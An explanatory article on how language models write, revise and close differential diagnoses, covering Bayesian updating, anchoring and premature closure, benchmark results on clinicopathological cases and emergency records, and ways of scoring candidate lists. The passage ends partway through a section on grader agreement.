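# Differential diagnosis by language models: producing, revising and closing a list of candidate diagnoses

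## What a differential diagnosis is and why it should stay open

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions, called candidates, that could explain a patient's symptoms, examination findings and test results. Clinicians usually rank the candidates and, as evidence comes in, remove some, move others up and occasionally add new ones. They need such lists because there are far more diseases than ways of feeling ill. One standard coding system includes around 13,000 conditions, but patients repeatedly come in with the same few complaints, such as fatigue or chest pain.

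Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will write a differential diagnosis for anyone who describes a patient to them. Medical knowledge helps with this, but it isn't enough for a model to handle the list well, because the list has to change as evidence arrives and somebody has to decide when to stop changing it.

### From complaint to diagnosis

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a US expert committee, describes diagnosis as a cycle. The clinician gathers information by interviewing and examining the patient, ordering tests or asking a colleague. The clinician then interprets the information and forms a working diagnosis, which may be a single condition or a differential. If the information does not yet explain the problem, the cycle starts again.

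An experienced clinician often thinks of the first candidates within minutes by recognising a pattern. The clinician then works more slowly, considering what findings each candidate should produce and checking whether the patient has them. In a patient with chest pain, for example, a burning pain after meals would fit acid reflux. Pressure spreading to the arm or jaw would fit acute coronary syndrome (a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, including heart attacks), and a blood test might show troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Sudden breathlessness, perhaps after recent surgery, would fit pulmonary embolism (a clot lodged in the arteries of the lung). Chest pain alone doesn't distinguish these conditions, because all three can cause it. The clinician needs a discriminating finding, one that is much more likely under one candidate than under the others.

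Once only one or two candidates remain, the clinician checks whether the leading diagnosis explains all the findings and fits the patient's risk factors, and whether a single diagnosis is enough. According to the National Academies, the clinician needs to reduce uncertainty only enough to choose the next step in care well. Sometimes the clinician treats the patient before confirming a diagnosis and uses the response as evidence, though this evidence is weak because people also get better for unrelated reasons.

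A differential diagnosis should take into account how dangerous a condition is as well as how likely it is. A list for chest pain based on likelihood alone would hold mostly harmless conditions. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2021) reports that 5.1% of emergency patients with chest pain have acute coronary syndrome and more than half have a cause outside the heart. Yet the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2021), a summary of the US chest pain guideline, advises clinicians to focus on finding or excluding life-threatening causes early in every patient.

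An unlikely disease can still be worth treating or testing for, because the decision depends on benefit and harm as well as probability. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *B* the benefit of treating someone who has it and *H* the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is worth giving when *p* × *B* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *H* / (*B* + *H*). If the benefit is 19 times the harm, the threshold is 5%. A similar comparison applies to tests, so a clinician may rank pulmonary embolism third and still test for it first. But the list shouldn't include every conceivable disease, because tests can injure patients and false positives can lead to a string of further procedures.

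### Revising the list with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule states how much a new finding should change the probability of each candidate. For candidates D₁, D₂ and so on, and a finding F:

P(Dᵢ | F) = P(F | Dᵢ) × P(Dᵢ) / [P(F | D₁) × P(D₁) + P(F | D₂) × P(D₂) + …]

Here P(Dᵢ) is the probability of a candidate before the finding, P(F | Dᵢ) is how often patients with that condition have the finding, and P(Dᵢ | F) is the revised probability. One multiplies the first two numbers for each candidate and divides each product by the sum of the products, so that the results add up to 1.

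Suppose the clinician starts with probabilities of 0.70 for reflux, 0.20 for acute coronary syndrome and 0.10 for pulmonary embolism, then learns of a finding that occurs in 10% of patients with reflux, 20% of those with acute coronary syndrome and 80% of those with pulmonary embolism. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Candidate | Before | Probability of the finding | Product | After |
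|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

The products add up to 0.19, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Embolism, which began as the least likely candidate, now leads. Reflux began seven times as likely as embolism, but the finding is eight times as likely under embolism, so embolism ends slightly ahead, at 8 to 7. The probability of acute coronary syndrome has barely changed. Embolism is still more likely to be wrong than right, at 0.42, so a clinician who settled on it now would be as hasty as one who had settled on reflux at the start.

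Under the rule, a candidate with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because zero times anything is zero. If the clinician had left embolism off the list, the same finding would have moved reflux from 0.78 to 0.64 (with the probabilities of the two remaining candidates rescaled to add up to 1), and reflux would still look like clearly the most likely diagnosis. Applied correctly, the rule also gives the same final probabilities for the same findings, whatever order they arrive in.

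The starting probabilities matter as much as the findings. Pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour that can raise blood pressure, classically causes headache, sweating and a racing heart. A clinician who sees those symptoms in a patient with high blood pressure can easily overestimate the probability of the tumour, because the symptoms fit so well and the clinician forgets how rare the disease is. Few clinicians do the multiplication at the bedside, and the National Academies do not expect them to; they recommend the logic to guard against such errors.

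The rule as written also assumes that the list is complete and that the patient has exactly one of the conditions on it, but real patients can have a condition that isn't listed or more than one at once.

### Anchoring, premature closure and satisfaction of search

Medical writers have named dozens of errors in clinicians' thinking. In three of them, the list of candidate diagnoses stops changing too soon.

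Anchoring means giving more weight to an early hypothesis or finding than later evidence justifies. UCSF's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a teaching text, describes clinicians who keep basing decisions on an early piece of information despite what they learn later. In the chest pain example, an anchored clinician still considers reflux 70% likely after hearing about the new finding.

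Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before the evidence has ruled out serious alternatives. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry, in *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond*, links it to the maxim "When the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops." Here the clinician settles on reflux and never asks the question that would have revealed the finding. Anchoring often leads to premature closure, but a clinician can also close too early by reasoning sensibly from too little evidence.

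Satisfaction of search means that a clinician finds one diagnosis, which may be correct, and stops looking even though the patient has a second condition. I.M. Matters (2011), a magazine of the American College of Physicians, describes a radiologist who spotted a kidney tumour on an abdominal scan, stopped there, and missed the patient's appendicitis. A clinician could make the same mistake with a patient who has both reflux and an embolism, a combination the table above does not include.

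It is hard to establish how much harm these habits do, although diagnostic error itself is common. The National Academies think it likely that most people will experience at least one diagnostic error in their lifetime. In a Swiss study of 347 hospital patients, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewers found an error in 52 patients (15%) and judged that it had harmed 43 of those 52.

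*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) is the best-known attempt to sort diagnostic errors by cause. They collected 100 cases from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, reviewed the records and interviewed the clinicians where they could. Faulty thinking contributed to 74 cases, and organisational faults, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65. Both contributed to 46 cases, so 28 had a cognitive cause but no organisational one. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

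Other collections of errors look similar at first sight. In the Swiss study, the most common contributing factor was failure to consider the correct diagnosis, which occurred in 40 of the 52 patients. *Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care* (2012) cites a series of 583 errors with the same leading failure, and lists pulmonary embolism and coronary disease among the diagnoses doctors most often miss. But a doctor who never considered embolism may have closed the list too soon, or may not have known that embolism can cause the patient's symptoms, and the chart would look the same in either case. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues give knowledge the central role in diagnostic skill and say researchers still disagree widely about whether bias is the root cause of error. The answer matters for training, because teaching doctors to spot their own biases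 will do little to help those who lack the relevant knowledge.

Reviewers also know how the case ended, which affects how they judge it. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave 37 physicians eight written cases and a list of biases to look for. In half the cases the outcome implied that the diagnosis was right, and in the other half that it was wrong. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case in the first group and 3.45 in the second. They also did not agree on which biases were present, with agreement scores for individual biases ranging from 0.000 to 0.044, where 1 would mean full agreement. These results are a serious problem for any count of biases based on reviewing known errors, including the 2005 count that ranked premature closure first.

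One way to avoid the problem is to observe what doctors do without labelling it. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients with known heart failure who were short of breath. A nurse recorded the reason for each visit before the physician saw the patient, and 4.1% of these notes mentioned heart failure. After adjustment for measured differences between patients, physicians tested for pulmonary embolism in 8.8% of visits where the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4% of the others. When they did test, they started about 15 minutes later if the note mentioned heart failure.

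Patients with "heart failure" in the note were apparently no less likely to have an embolism, so a difference in risk does not seem to justify that gap. Within 30 days, doctors had diagnosed an embolism in 1.2% of them and 1.1% of the other patients. Given the uncertainty in these figures, their risk could be up to about a fifth lower, but they were tested a third less often. The comparison depends on missed embolisms being discovered within a month. Ly and colleagues add that the note may reflect something missing from the records, such as a patient telling everyone that the heart failure is back. They also expect anchoring to explain only a small part of delayed diagnosis overall. The study is still better evidence than a reviewer's verdict on a case that went wrong.

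### What a language model does with a case

Researchers have since reported both anchoring and premature closure in language models, but a model arrives at a diagnosis differently from a clinician. It takes in the case as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the string and repeats, and it writes a differential diagnosis in the same way. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) points out that the probabilities inside the model belong to sequences of words, not to diseases. "Pulmonary embolism", "PE" and "a clot in the lung" are one disease but three strings, each with its own probability. The model keeps no explicit table of candidate diagnoses whose probabilities must add up to 1, and nothing in the procedure forces it to apply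 Bayes' rule when a new finding arrives. It may still behave as if it did, because it has learned from a great deal of medical writing. It can also write out such a table and update it if asked, but the accuracy of those numbers has to be tested.

Older diagnostic programs kept an explicit score for each candidate diagnosis. INTERNIST-1, which Jack Myers, Harry Pople and colleagues developed at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, covered several hundred diseases. For each link between a disease and a finding, experts entered one number for how strongly the finding suggested the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had it. The program gave a disease points for the findings it explained, and subtracted points for expected findings that were absent and for important findings the disease didn't explain. It then asked questions to separate the leader from its closest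 rivals, and settled on a diagnosis only when the leader was far enough ahead. The scores were not probabilities, and entering the numbers took experts years. But a user could look up how the candidates compared at any moment and how large a lead had ended the search, whereas an outsider has to infer both from a language model's answers.

How much we can infer from a model's score depends on the kind of test. A full-information test shows the model the whole case at once. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 193 questions from a sample paper for a British postgraduate medical exam, each with the complete description and five possible answers. The model got 94.8% right in its fast mode and 97.2% in the mode that reasons at length before answering. Scores like these show that the model can pick the right answer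 when it is given the evidence and the options. They are weak evidence of whether it would have thought of those options itself or asked for the deciding test.

A sequential test reveals the case in steps, either on a fixed schedule or when the model requests information. With the chest pain patient, the tester would give the complaint, ask for a ranked list, then add the new finding and check whether the model now ranks embolism above reflux. In the on-request version, the finding stays hidden until the model requests it, and the tester can also record the model's commitment, the point at which it submits one diagnosis as its answer.

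The difference matters most for the errors defined above. Diyasena and colleagues had two reviewers sort the model's wrong answers into categories that included anchoring and premature closure. Their example of premature closure is a model that diagnoses iron deficiency anaemia from the opening sentence and fails to account for the weight loss and altered bowel habit that point to colorectal cancer. In a full-information test, though, the model receives the whole description before it starts writing, so nobody can observe it stopping after the opening sentence. The reviewers had to infer the error from the model's explanation with the official answer beside them, much like the physicians who saw twice as many biases once they knew that a case had ended badly. In a sequential test, the tester can compare the model's lists from before and after the decisive finding.

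## How a model produces a list of candidate diagnoses

The list a model writes depends partly on the wording of the prompt. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) asked a Google model for the ten most likely diagnoses and told it to "try to cover many unique possibilities". The prompt in *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) limits the list to between one and five diagnoses, ordered from most to least likely, and forbids the model to assume facts that are not in the case.

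A longer list is more likely to include the reference diagnosis, the one the test counts as correct. The Google model put it first in 29% of cases and somewhere among its ten candidates in 59%. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first k candidates, so a top-10 figure from one study isn't comparable with a top-5 figure from another.

Longer lists also give the reader more to work through. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, used lists of up to ten candidates that three 2023 models had written for 392 published cases. Physicians had judged 823 of the candidates correct and 10,875 incorrect, or about 13 wrong for every right one. Much of that ratio comes from the length of the lists, since a list of ten with one right answer has nine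 wrong ones.

### Each candidate depends on the ones before it

When a model writes a candidate, the ones above it are already part of its input. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the first three candidates, the probability of the list is:

P(d₁, d₂, d₃ | case) = P(d₁ | case) × P(d₂ | case, d₁) × P(d₃ | case, d₁, d₂)

The second candidate depends on the first as well as on the patient. This lets the model avoid repeating itself, but it can also skew the rest of the list towards the first candidate.

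*Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) includes a case of Langerhans cell histiocytosis, a rare disease in which certain immune cells build up in the organs. OpenAI's GPT-4 began its list with a condition involving eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, and seven of its nine candidates have "eosinophilic" in their names. The list omits the correct diagnosis, which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked first.

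The GPT-4 list may have drifted because of its first candidate, or the model may have treated eosinophils as the key finding from the start. One finished list isn't enough to tell which, but a tester could find out by giving the model the same case and a different first candidate, then having it continue the list.

Output formats can strengthen the effect. The prompt in *From Hindsight to Foresight* requires the model to fill in a field for its top diagnosis before writing the differential, whose first entry must match that field. Unless the model has reasoned beforehand, it gives its top diagnosis before it has written down any alternatives.

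### Ways to widen the list

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different list next time. The simplest way to widen a differential is to ask several times and merge the answers, but a second list may name the same diseases in different words. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) addresses this in a test on 302 journal cases. On each attempt, the model submits up to seven diagnoses and finds the code for each in a standard medical vocabulary. The score is the share of a human-written reference list that the attempts together cover, so a synonym for an earlier candidate does not raise the score.

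Figures in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) suggest that running the same model again can correct almost as many missed diagnoses as switching to a different one. The researchers ran 150 simulated consultations with five AI systems, including their company's own product, Doctorina. Doctorina's first choice missed the reference diagnosis in 27 cases. By the paper's agreement figures, a second run of Doctorina got 10 of those 27 right, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got 12 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 11. The first run had failed to produce an answer in at most two of the ten cases that Doctorina's second run got right. The questions put to the simulated patient also differed between runs, so some of the variation comes from different evidence.

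Together, the other four systems recovered 19 of the 27 missed cases. That would bring the total to 142 of 150, but only for someone who already knew which system to believe in each case. In practice, merging the systems' lists produces a longer list that still needs ranking.

The models in *RareLens* (2026) together produced an average of 26.7 distinct candidates per rare-disease case. The project's own system, RareDiagnosis, reduces that spread to one short ranked list. Given only what a doctor would know at the first visit, it ranked the reference diagnosis first in 65.5% of 8,567 cases and in the top five in 79.6%. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, the best of the 11 other models, were 57.1% and 72.3%. Microsoft's step-by-step diagnostic system produces varied candidates by simulating a panel of experts, according to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors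 in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026).

Many newer models write out their reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they start the answer. This lets them raise and compare candidates before writing the first line of the list. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model of this kind, with GPT-4 on 70 published cases. The o1-preview lists contained the exact diagnosis or something very close in 88.6% of cases, against 72.9% for GPT-4. o1-preview scored higher than GPT-4 on 17 cases, lower on 5 and the same on 48.

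The two models differ in more than their reasoning, so we can't credit the whole gain to it. The GPT-5.2 exam results in the previous section compare two modes of a single model and show a gain of only 2.4 percentage points, but the exam supplied the candidate diagnoses, so the model didn't have to produce them. Reasoning also didn't clearly help with dangerous conditions. On 18 teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, not significantly more than GPT-4 or physicians did.

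A model can also search the medical literature before answering. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, built a system called CaBot that can make up to 25 searches of article abstracts while it works on a differential. In their tests, o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, found the right source for a medical claim 25% of the time from memory and 47% of the time with search. Better citations help a reader check the list, but this result doesn't show that searching improves the list.

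In a later version of the paper, the researchers gave CaBot referral letters for 72 patients whom earlier doctors had failed to diagnose. It named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases (64%). A specialist network had evaluated and diagnosed 26 of the patients, and CaBot named the correct diagnosis for 13 of them. The other 46 patients had only a diagnosis suggested by a review of their records, and CaBot matched it in 33 cases. The researchers did not run the same letters without literature search, so it is unknown how much the search contributed.

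The last option is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on medical text. Google's 2023 model was a version of its general model PaLM 2 with extra training on medical questions, conversations and summaries of patient records. In a comparison on 70 cases, it beat GPT-4 at every list length of two or more diagnoses, but not when only the first choice counted. The two systems were built on different base models, so fine-tuning may not account for all of the difference.

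For rare diseases, the evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested openly available models on real hospital notes and found that they did poorly and that biomedical fine-tuning didn't necessarily help. The paper attributes the poor results more to ranking than to missing information, because most patients had at least one feature from the standard description of their disease. This is weak evidence, since a single shared feature might be as common as fever.

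Models do much better on tidier cases. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* used one case for each of 40 diseases. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each diagnosed 36 correctly, and DeepSeek-V3.2 diagnosed 27. These were mostly stronger models than the ones in *MIMIC-RD*, so the quality of the notes explains only part of the gap between the two studies.

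### Google's study of clinicians with and without a model

Most of the well-known results come from the clinicopathological conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* and its predecessor have published for over a century. At each conference, an expert who usually had no part in the patient's care receives a written account of a difficult case and reasons aloud towards a diagnosis. The hospital's doctors then reveal the answer.

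McDuff and colleagues used 302 of these cases from 2013 to 2023 and had two of twenty US internists read each one. Each internist first wrote a list of three to ten candidates unaided. The researchers then randomly assigned one of the two to revise their list with internet search and other references, and the other to revise with the same resources plus access to the Google model.

| Who wrote the list | Reference diagnosis first | Among the first ten |
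|---|---|---|
| Clinicians unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with the model | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| Model alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

The model helped clinicians think of more diseases but barely helped them choose among the candidates. With the model, they listed the reference diagnosis 7 percentage points more often than with search, but ranked it first only 1 point more often. Their lists were also slightly longer with the model, averaging 7.6 candidates rather than 6.9, which accounts for some of the 7-point difference.

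The model group also had more room to improve. Specialists who had read the full reports found the reference diagnosis in 29% of its unaided lists, compared with 37% of the search group's. The model added the reference diagnosis to 73 lists that had lacked it, and search added it to 37.

Clinicians who used the model still did worse on this measure than the model alone, even though they had images and laboratory tables that the model was not given. The percentages in the table come from a judge model, another Google system that classified whether each candidate matched the answer. The specialists were a little stricter and found the exact diagnosis in 54% of the model's lists.

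### Results since then

General models soon exceeded that figure without special medical training. The table covers only conference cases. The studies used different selections of these cases, and "in the list" usually means among about ten candidates.

| Study | Model | Cases | Grader | First | In the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | Google's medical PaLM 2 | 302 | Judge model | 29% | 59% |
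| Buckley, Crowe and colleagues | GPT-4 | 70 | Two physicians | 37% | 64% |
| Buckley, Crowe and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | 70 | Two physicians | 41% | 70% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | o1-preview | 143 | Two physicians | 52% | 78% |
| Buckley, Conci and colleagues | o3 | 377 | Judge model | 60% | 84% |

The gap between Llama and GPT-4 is only four cases and could easily be due to chance. The result still mattered in 2025 because a hospital can run Llama on its own computers without sending patient data to an outside company.

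The last row comes from CPC-Bench, a set of ten tests that Buckley, Conci and colleagues built from the conferences. In the differential diagnosis test, a model receives the full text of the case presentation and must produce a ranked list of ten candidates. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the reference diagnosis in 78% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 69%. GPT-4.1 graded the lists. On 1,467 lists that physicians had already graded, its grades matched theirs 86% of the time.

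Llama 3.1 405B scored 58% on CPC-Bench and 70% in the smaller study, which used different cases and graders. That 12-point difference is as large as the differences between many of the models in the table, so small differences between rows mean little. The rise from 59% to 84%, however, is too large to dismiss.

How strictly the graders match diagnoses matters at least as much. The o1-preview lists contained the exact diagnosis in 78.3% of cases, but the figure rose to 97.9% when the graders also accepted candidates that were very close or might have helped. A list can also earn full marks with the wrong disease at the top. The study's 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues), includes such a list for a patient with a skin infection caused by the bacterium *Erysipelothrix*, in which the model ranked anthrax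 as most likely and the correct diagnosis third.

The models in these studies easily beat the physicians, but the comparison is narrow because two of the papers use the same 20 internists, who spent about seven minutes revising each list. CPC-Bench takes its human baseline from the Google study's search group, which ranked the correct diagnosis first in 24% of cases and included it in the top ten in 45%. Brodeur and colleagues took their physician baseline for the conference cases from the same study.

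The emergency department experiment by Brodeur and colleagues is stronger, because the doctors and the model worked from the same patients' records. The researchers randomly selected patients whom a Boston hospital had admitted from its emergency department, and analysed 76 cases. For each case, OpenAI's o1 and two internists listed up to five candidate diagnoses when a nurse first assessed the patient, again after the emergency physician's evaluation, and again on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians, who were also co-authors, established the final diagnosis from the whole record and graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell.

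| List contains the exact or a very close diagnosis | First assessment | Emergency physician | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at the start, when the least information was available. By the time of admission, it was less than 3 points ahead of the better physician, and the overall difference was no longer statistically significant. Adam Rodman, a co-author, told Michigan Public that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). That seems a fair description of the notes, which the researchers took directly from the hospital's records.

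But those notes also contained other people's opinions. According to the preprint, the first set included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, and the later ones included the treating doctors' reasoning and their assessment on admission. The model and the two internists had the same help, so the comparison between them is fair, but the 81.6% doesn't measure how well a model would do with only the patient's symptoms and test results. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, made the related point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to write a second opinion, and no one was making decisions about a patient in real time.

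OpenAI has long since replaced o1, and Nkansah and colleagues tested models from 2026 in Polish-language consultations, although the patients were synthetic and the models and physicians had to ask for the information they wanted. Kimi K3 named the reference diagnosis first in 78.7% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 74.0%, GPT-5.6-sol in 70.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 66.7%. Eight Polish physicians averaged 57.0%.

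When the alternatives on each case's reference list were also accepted, the physicians' score rose to 85.0%, ahead of GPT-5.6-sol (82.0%) and Gemini (78.7%) but still behind Kimi and Claude (both 90% or more). Many of the physicians' first choices that had been counted as wrong were evidently reasonable. Reviewers graded the physicians and these four models in separate batches, so small gaps between them are unreliable.

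### What a published case gives away

The conference cases appear in a widely read medical journal, so a model may have been trained on them and their answers. McDuff and colleagues searched their model's training text for any stretch of 512 characters that also appeared in a case. They found a match for 51 of the 302 cases, all published before 2022. On the 65 newer cases, the model's top-10 accuracy was 55.4%, slightly lower than its overall score, but it ranked the correct diagnosis first more often than it did overall.

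Other researchers compared a model's results on cases from before and after its training data ended. The o1-preview lists included the reference diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 did about as well on 22 new cases (73%) as on the 70 older ones.

These checks found no clear signs of memorisation, but they could easily have missed a moderate amount, because there were few new cases and a search for identical text won't catch a summary of a case on someone's blog. Cases that have never been public are better evidence. These include the emergency department records and six old test cases that researchers have kept unpublished for this purpose. o1-preview earned a median of 97% of the available points on those six.

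Even a conference case that is new to the model was prepared by people who knew the diagnosis when they decided what to include. McDuff and colleagues describe these cases as puzzles with enough clues for a specialist to reach the answer. Nobody could write such a complete and orderly account at the start of a real illness.

Buckley, Conci and colleagues tested one kind of clue by deleting the normal findings from each case, such as a statement that the patient had no swollen lymph nodes. The share of cases in which models put the right diagnosis first fell by 4 to 5 percentage points on average. Any good diagnostician would be expected to do somewhat worse without these findings, because they are evidence against some diseases. But they also show what a doctor thought was worth checking, and losing that clue may explain part of the drop.

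The cases are also chosen to be rare and difficult, so they can't show whether a model suggests rare diseases too readily. Such a model would do well on them but badly in a clinic where most chest pain is harmless. Producing the list may also be harder than giving the final diagnosis. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) cites PrIME-LLM, an evaluation in which 21 models did worse on the differential than on the final diagnosis.

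CPC-Bench shows most directly how much the finished write-up contributes to a model's accuracy. In another of its tests, the researchers split each case into the events of the patient's illness and asked for a new list after each one. With only the first event, which might be a few months of symptoms at home, o3 listed the reference diagnosis in 27% of cases, compared with 84% when it read the whole presentation. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, listed it in 24% after the first event. By the fifth event, o3 had gained 29 percentage points and GPT-4o 15, so almost all of o3's advantage came from how it used the later evidence.

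## Judging whether the list is a good differential

Most of the scores in the previous section depend on whether the reference diagnosis appears in the list and how high it ranks. Suppose two models put acute coronary syndrome first for a patient with chest pain. One then lists pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery), while the other lists hay fever and tennis elbow. If the patient turns out to have acute coronary syndrome, both lists get full marks, although only the first is a usable differential.

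### Measures that look for one right answer

Top-k accuracy ignores every candidate except the right one, so a model can score well on top-10 accuracy by making one good guess and filling the other nine places with common causes of the complaint, without comparing any of them. Matching can also be very strict. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* counted only exact matches. The researchers concede that this gave no credit for naming the right family of diseases, which might still get a patient to a specialist centre or a genetic test.

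The Bond scale, which William Bond and colleagues devised for a 2012 evaluation of diagnostic software, gives partial credit for near misses. A list earns 5 points if it contains the exact diagnosis, 4 for something very close, 3 for something related that might have helped, 2 for something related that probably would not have helped, and 0 if nothing comes close. Brodeur and colleagues graded o1-preview's lists this way. But the score depends only on the list's best candidate, wherever it ranks, so ten rare diseases chosen at random would earn 5 points if one happened to be right.

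Other scales grade the reasoning that comes with the list. The R-IDEA score, which Hirosawa and colleagues describe, gives up to ten points for the summary of the case, the differential, the explanation of the leading diagnosis and the justification of the alternatives. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* suggests marking the differential itself from 1 to 5. A list that includes a relevant diagnosis but omits an important alternative gets 2. To get 5, the answer must name discriminating findings, consider dangerous conditions that resemble the likely ones, and account for how common each candidate is.

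Under the rubric, graders also use only the evidence available when the model wrote the list. In the chest pain example, putting reflux first was reasonable before the new finding arrived, so a grader should not mark it down because the patient turned out to have an embolism. This way of grading is closer than top-k accuracy to what clinicians mean by a good differential. Even so, graders see only the reasons a model gives, and the model could have chosen its candidates by habit and then attached a plausible reason to each.

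### Measures that use a whole reference list

If experts or a program supply a full reference list of acceptable candidates, a tester can compare the model's list with it. Precision is the share of the model's candidates that appear on the reference list. Recall is the share of the reference list that the model names.

Suppose the reference list for a patient with chest pain is reflux, acute coronary syndrome, pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection, and the model lists reflux, acute coronary syndrome, muscle strain, anxiety and pneumonia. Two candidates match, so precision is 2/5, or 40%, and recall is 2/4, or 50%. Researchers often combine the two as F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 44%. Padding the list with more candidates tends to raise recall but lower precision.

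Few datasets include a reference differential for every patient. The best-known exception is DDXPlus, which Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues published in 2022. It contains about 1.3 million synthetic patients and 49 conditions, and gives each patient a true condition and a differential with probabilities. Because a rule-based diagnostic program produced those differentials, a high score shows agreement with the program, but not necessarily with a good doctor. A model could also learn which conditions the program usually groups together and repeat the same group for, say, every patient with chest pain.

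Ordinary precision and recall also treat all omissions alike. In the example, the model missed embolism and dissection, either of which can kill within hours, but its recall would have been the same if it had missed reflux and only one of them. Some researchers therefore measure coverage of dangerous conditions separately, as Brodeur and colleagues did for o1-preview. A model could do well on this measure by adding the same emergencies to every list, whatever the patient's age or symptoms. Such lists lead to unnecessary scans, so researchers also need to measure precision.

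### Scoring candidates by how predictable they are

Hirosawa and colleagues tried a method that needs no reference list when it is used. A second model reads the case, followed by the words "The final diagnosis is", and the researchers calculate how predictable it finds each candidate. If a candidate *d* consists of tokens x₁ to x_N and *c* is the case, the conditional perplexity is:

PPL(d | c) = [P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(x_N | c, x₁, …, x_N₋₁)]^(−1/N)

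A lower score means a more predictable name. The exponent averages over the tokens so that long names aren't penalised for their length, but this can reverse the order of two candidates. A one-token diagnosis with a probability of 0.05 scores 20, while a two-token diagnosis whose tokens have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.5 gets a better score of 10, even though the probability of the whole name is only 0.01. Later tokens can be easy to predict from earlier ones, as "inhibitor" is after "immune checkpoint", whether or not the patient has ever taken such a drug.

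Hirosawa and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to measure the perplexity of each candidate in the three 2023 models' lists from the previous section. The median was 43.3 for correct candidates and 133.3 for incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate, the correct one has the lower perplexity about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting the words each diagnosis shares with the case report identifies the correct one only 57% of the time, so perplexity reflects more than copied words.

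Perplexity is much less useful for ordering one patient's list. The correct diagnosis scored better than every incorrect one in only about a quarter of the lists that contained it. For GPT-4, this happened in 82 of 340 lists, whereas GPT-4 itself had ranked the correct diagnosis first in 214, so re-sorting by perplexity would have made those lists considerably worse. A larger or medically trained scoring model might do better. The researchers did not score the diagnoses against other patients' descriptions, which would have shown how much of the signal comes from the patient and how much from the familiarity of the diagnosis's name.

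### How closely graders agree

Someone has to decide whether each candidate matches the final diagnosis. Two general internists did this for the lists that Hirosawa and colleagues later rescored, without knowing which model had written them. They accepted a candidate if it was close enough to the final diagnosis for the patient to get appropriate treatment, and a third internist settled disagreements. In that dataset, "metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma" counted as a match for "soft tissue metastasis from pancreatic adenocarcinoma".

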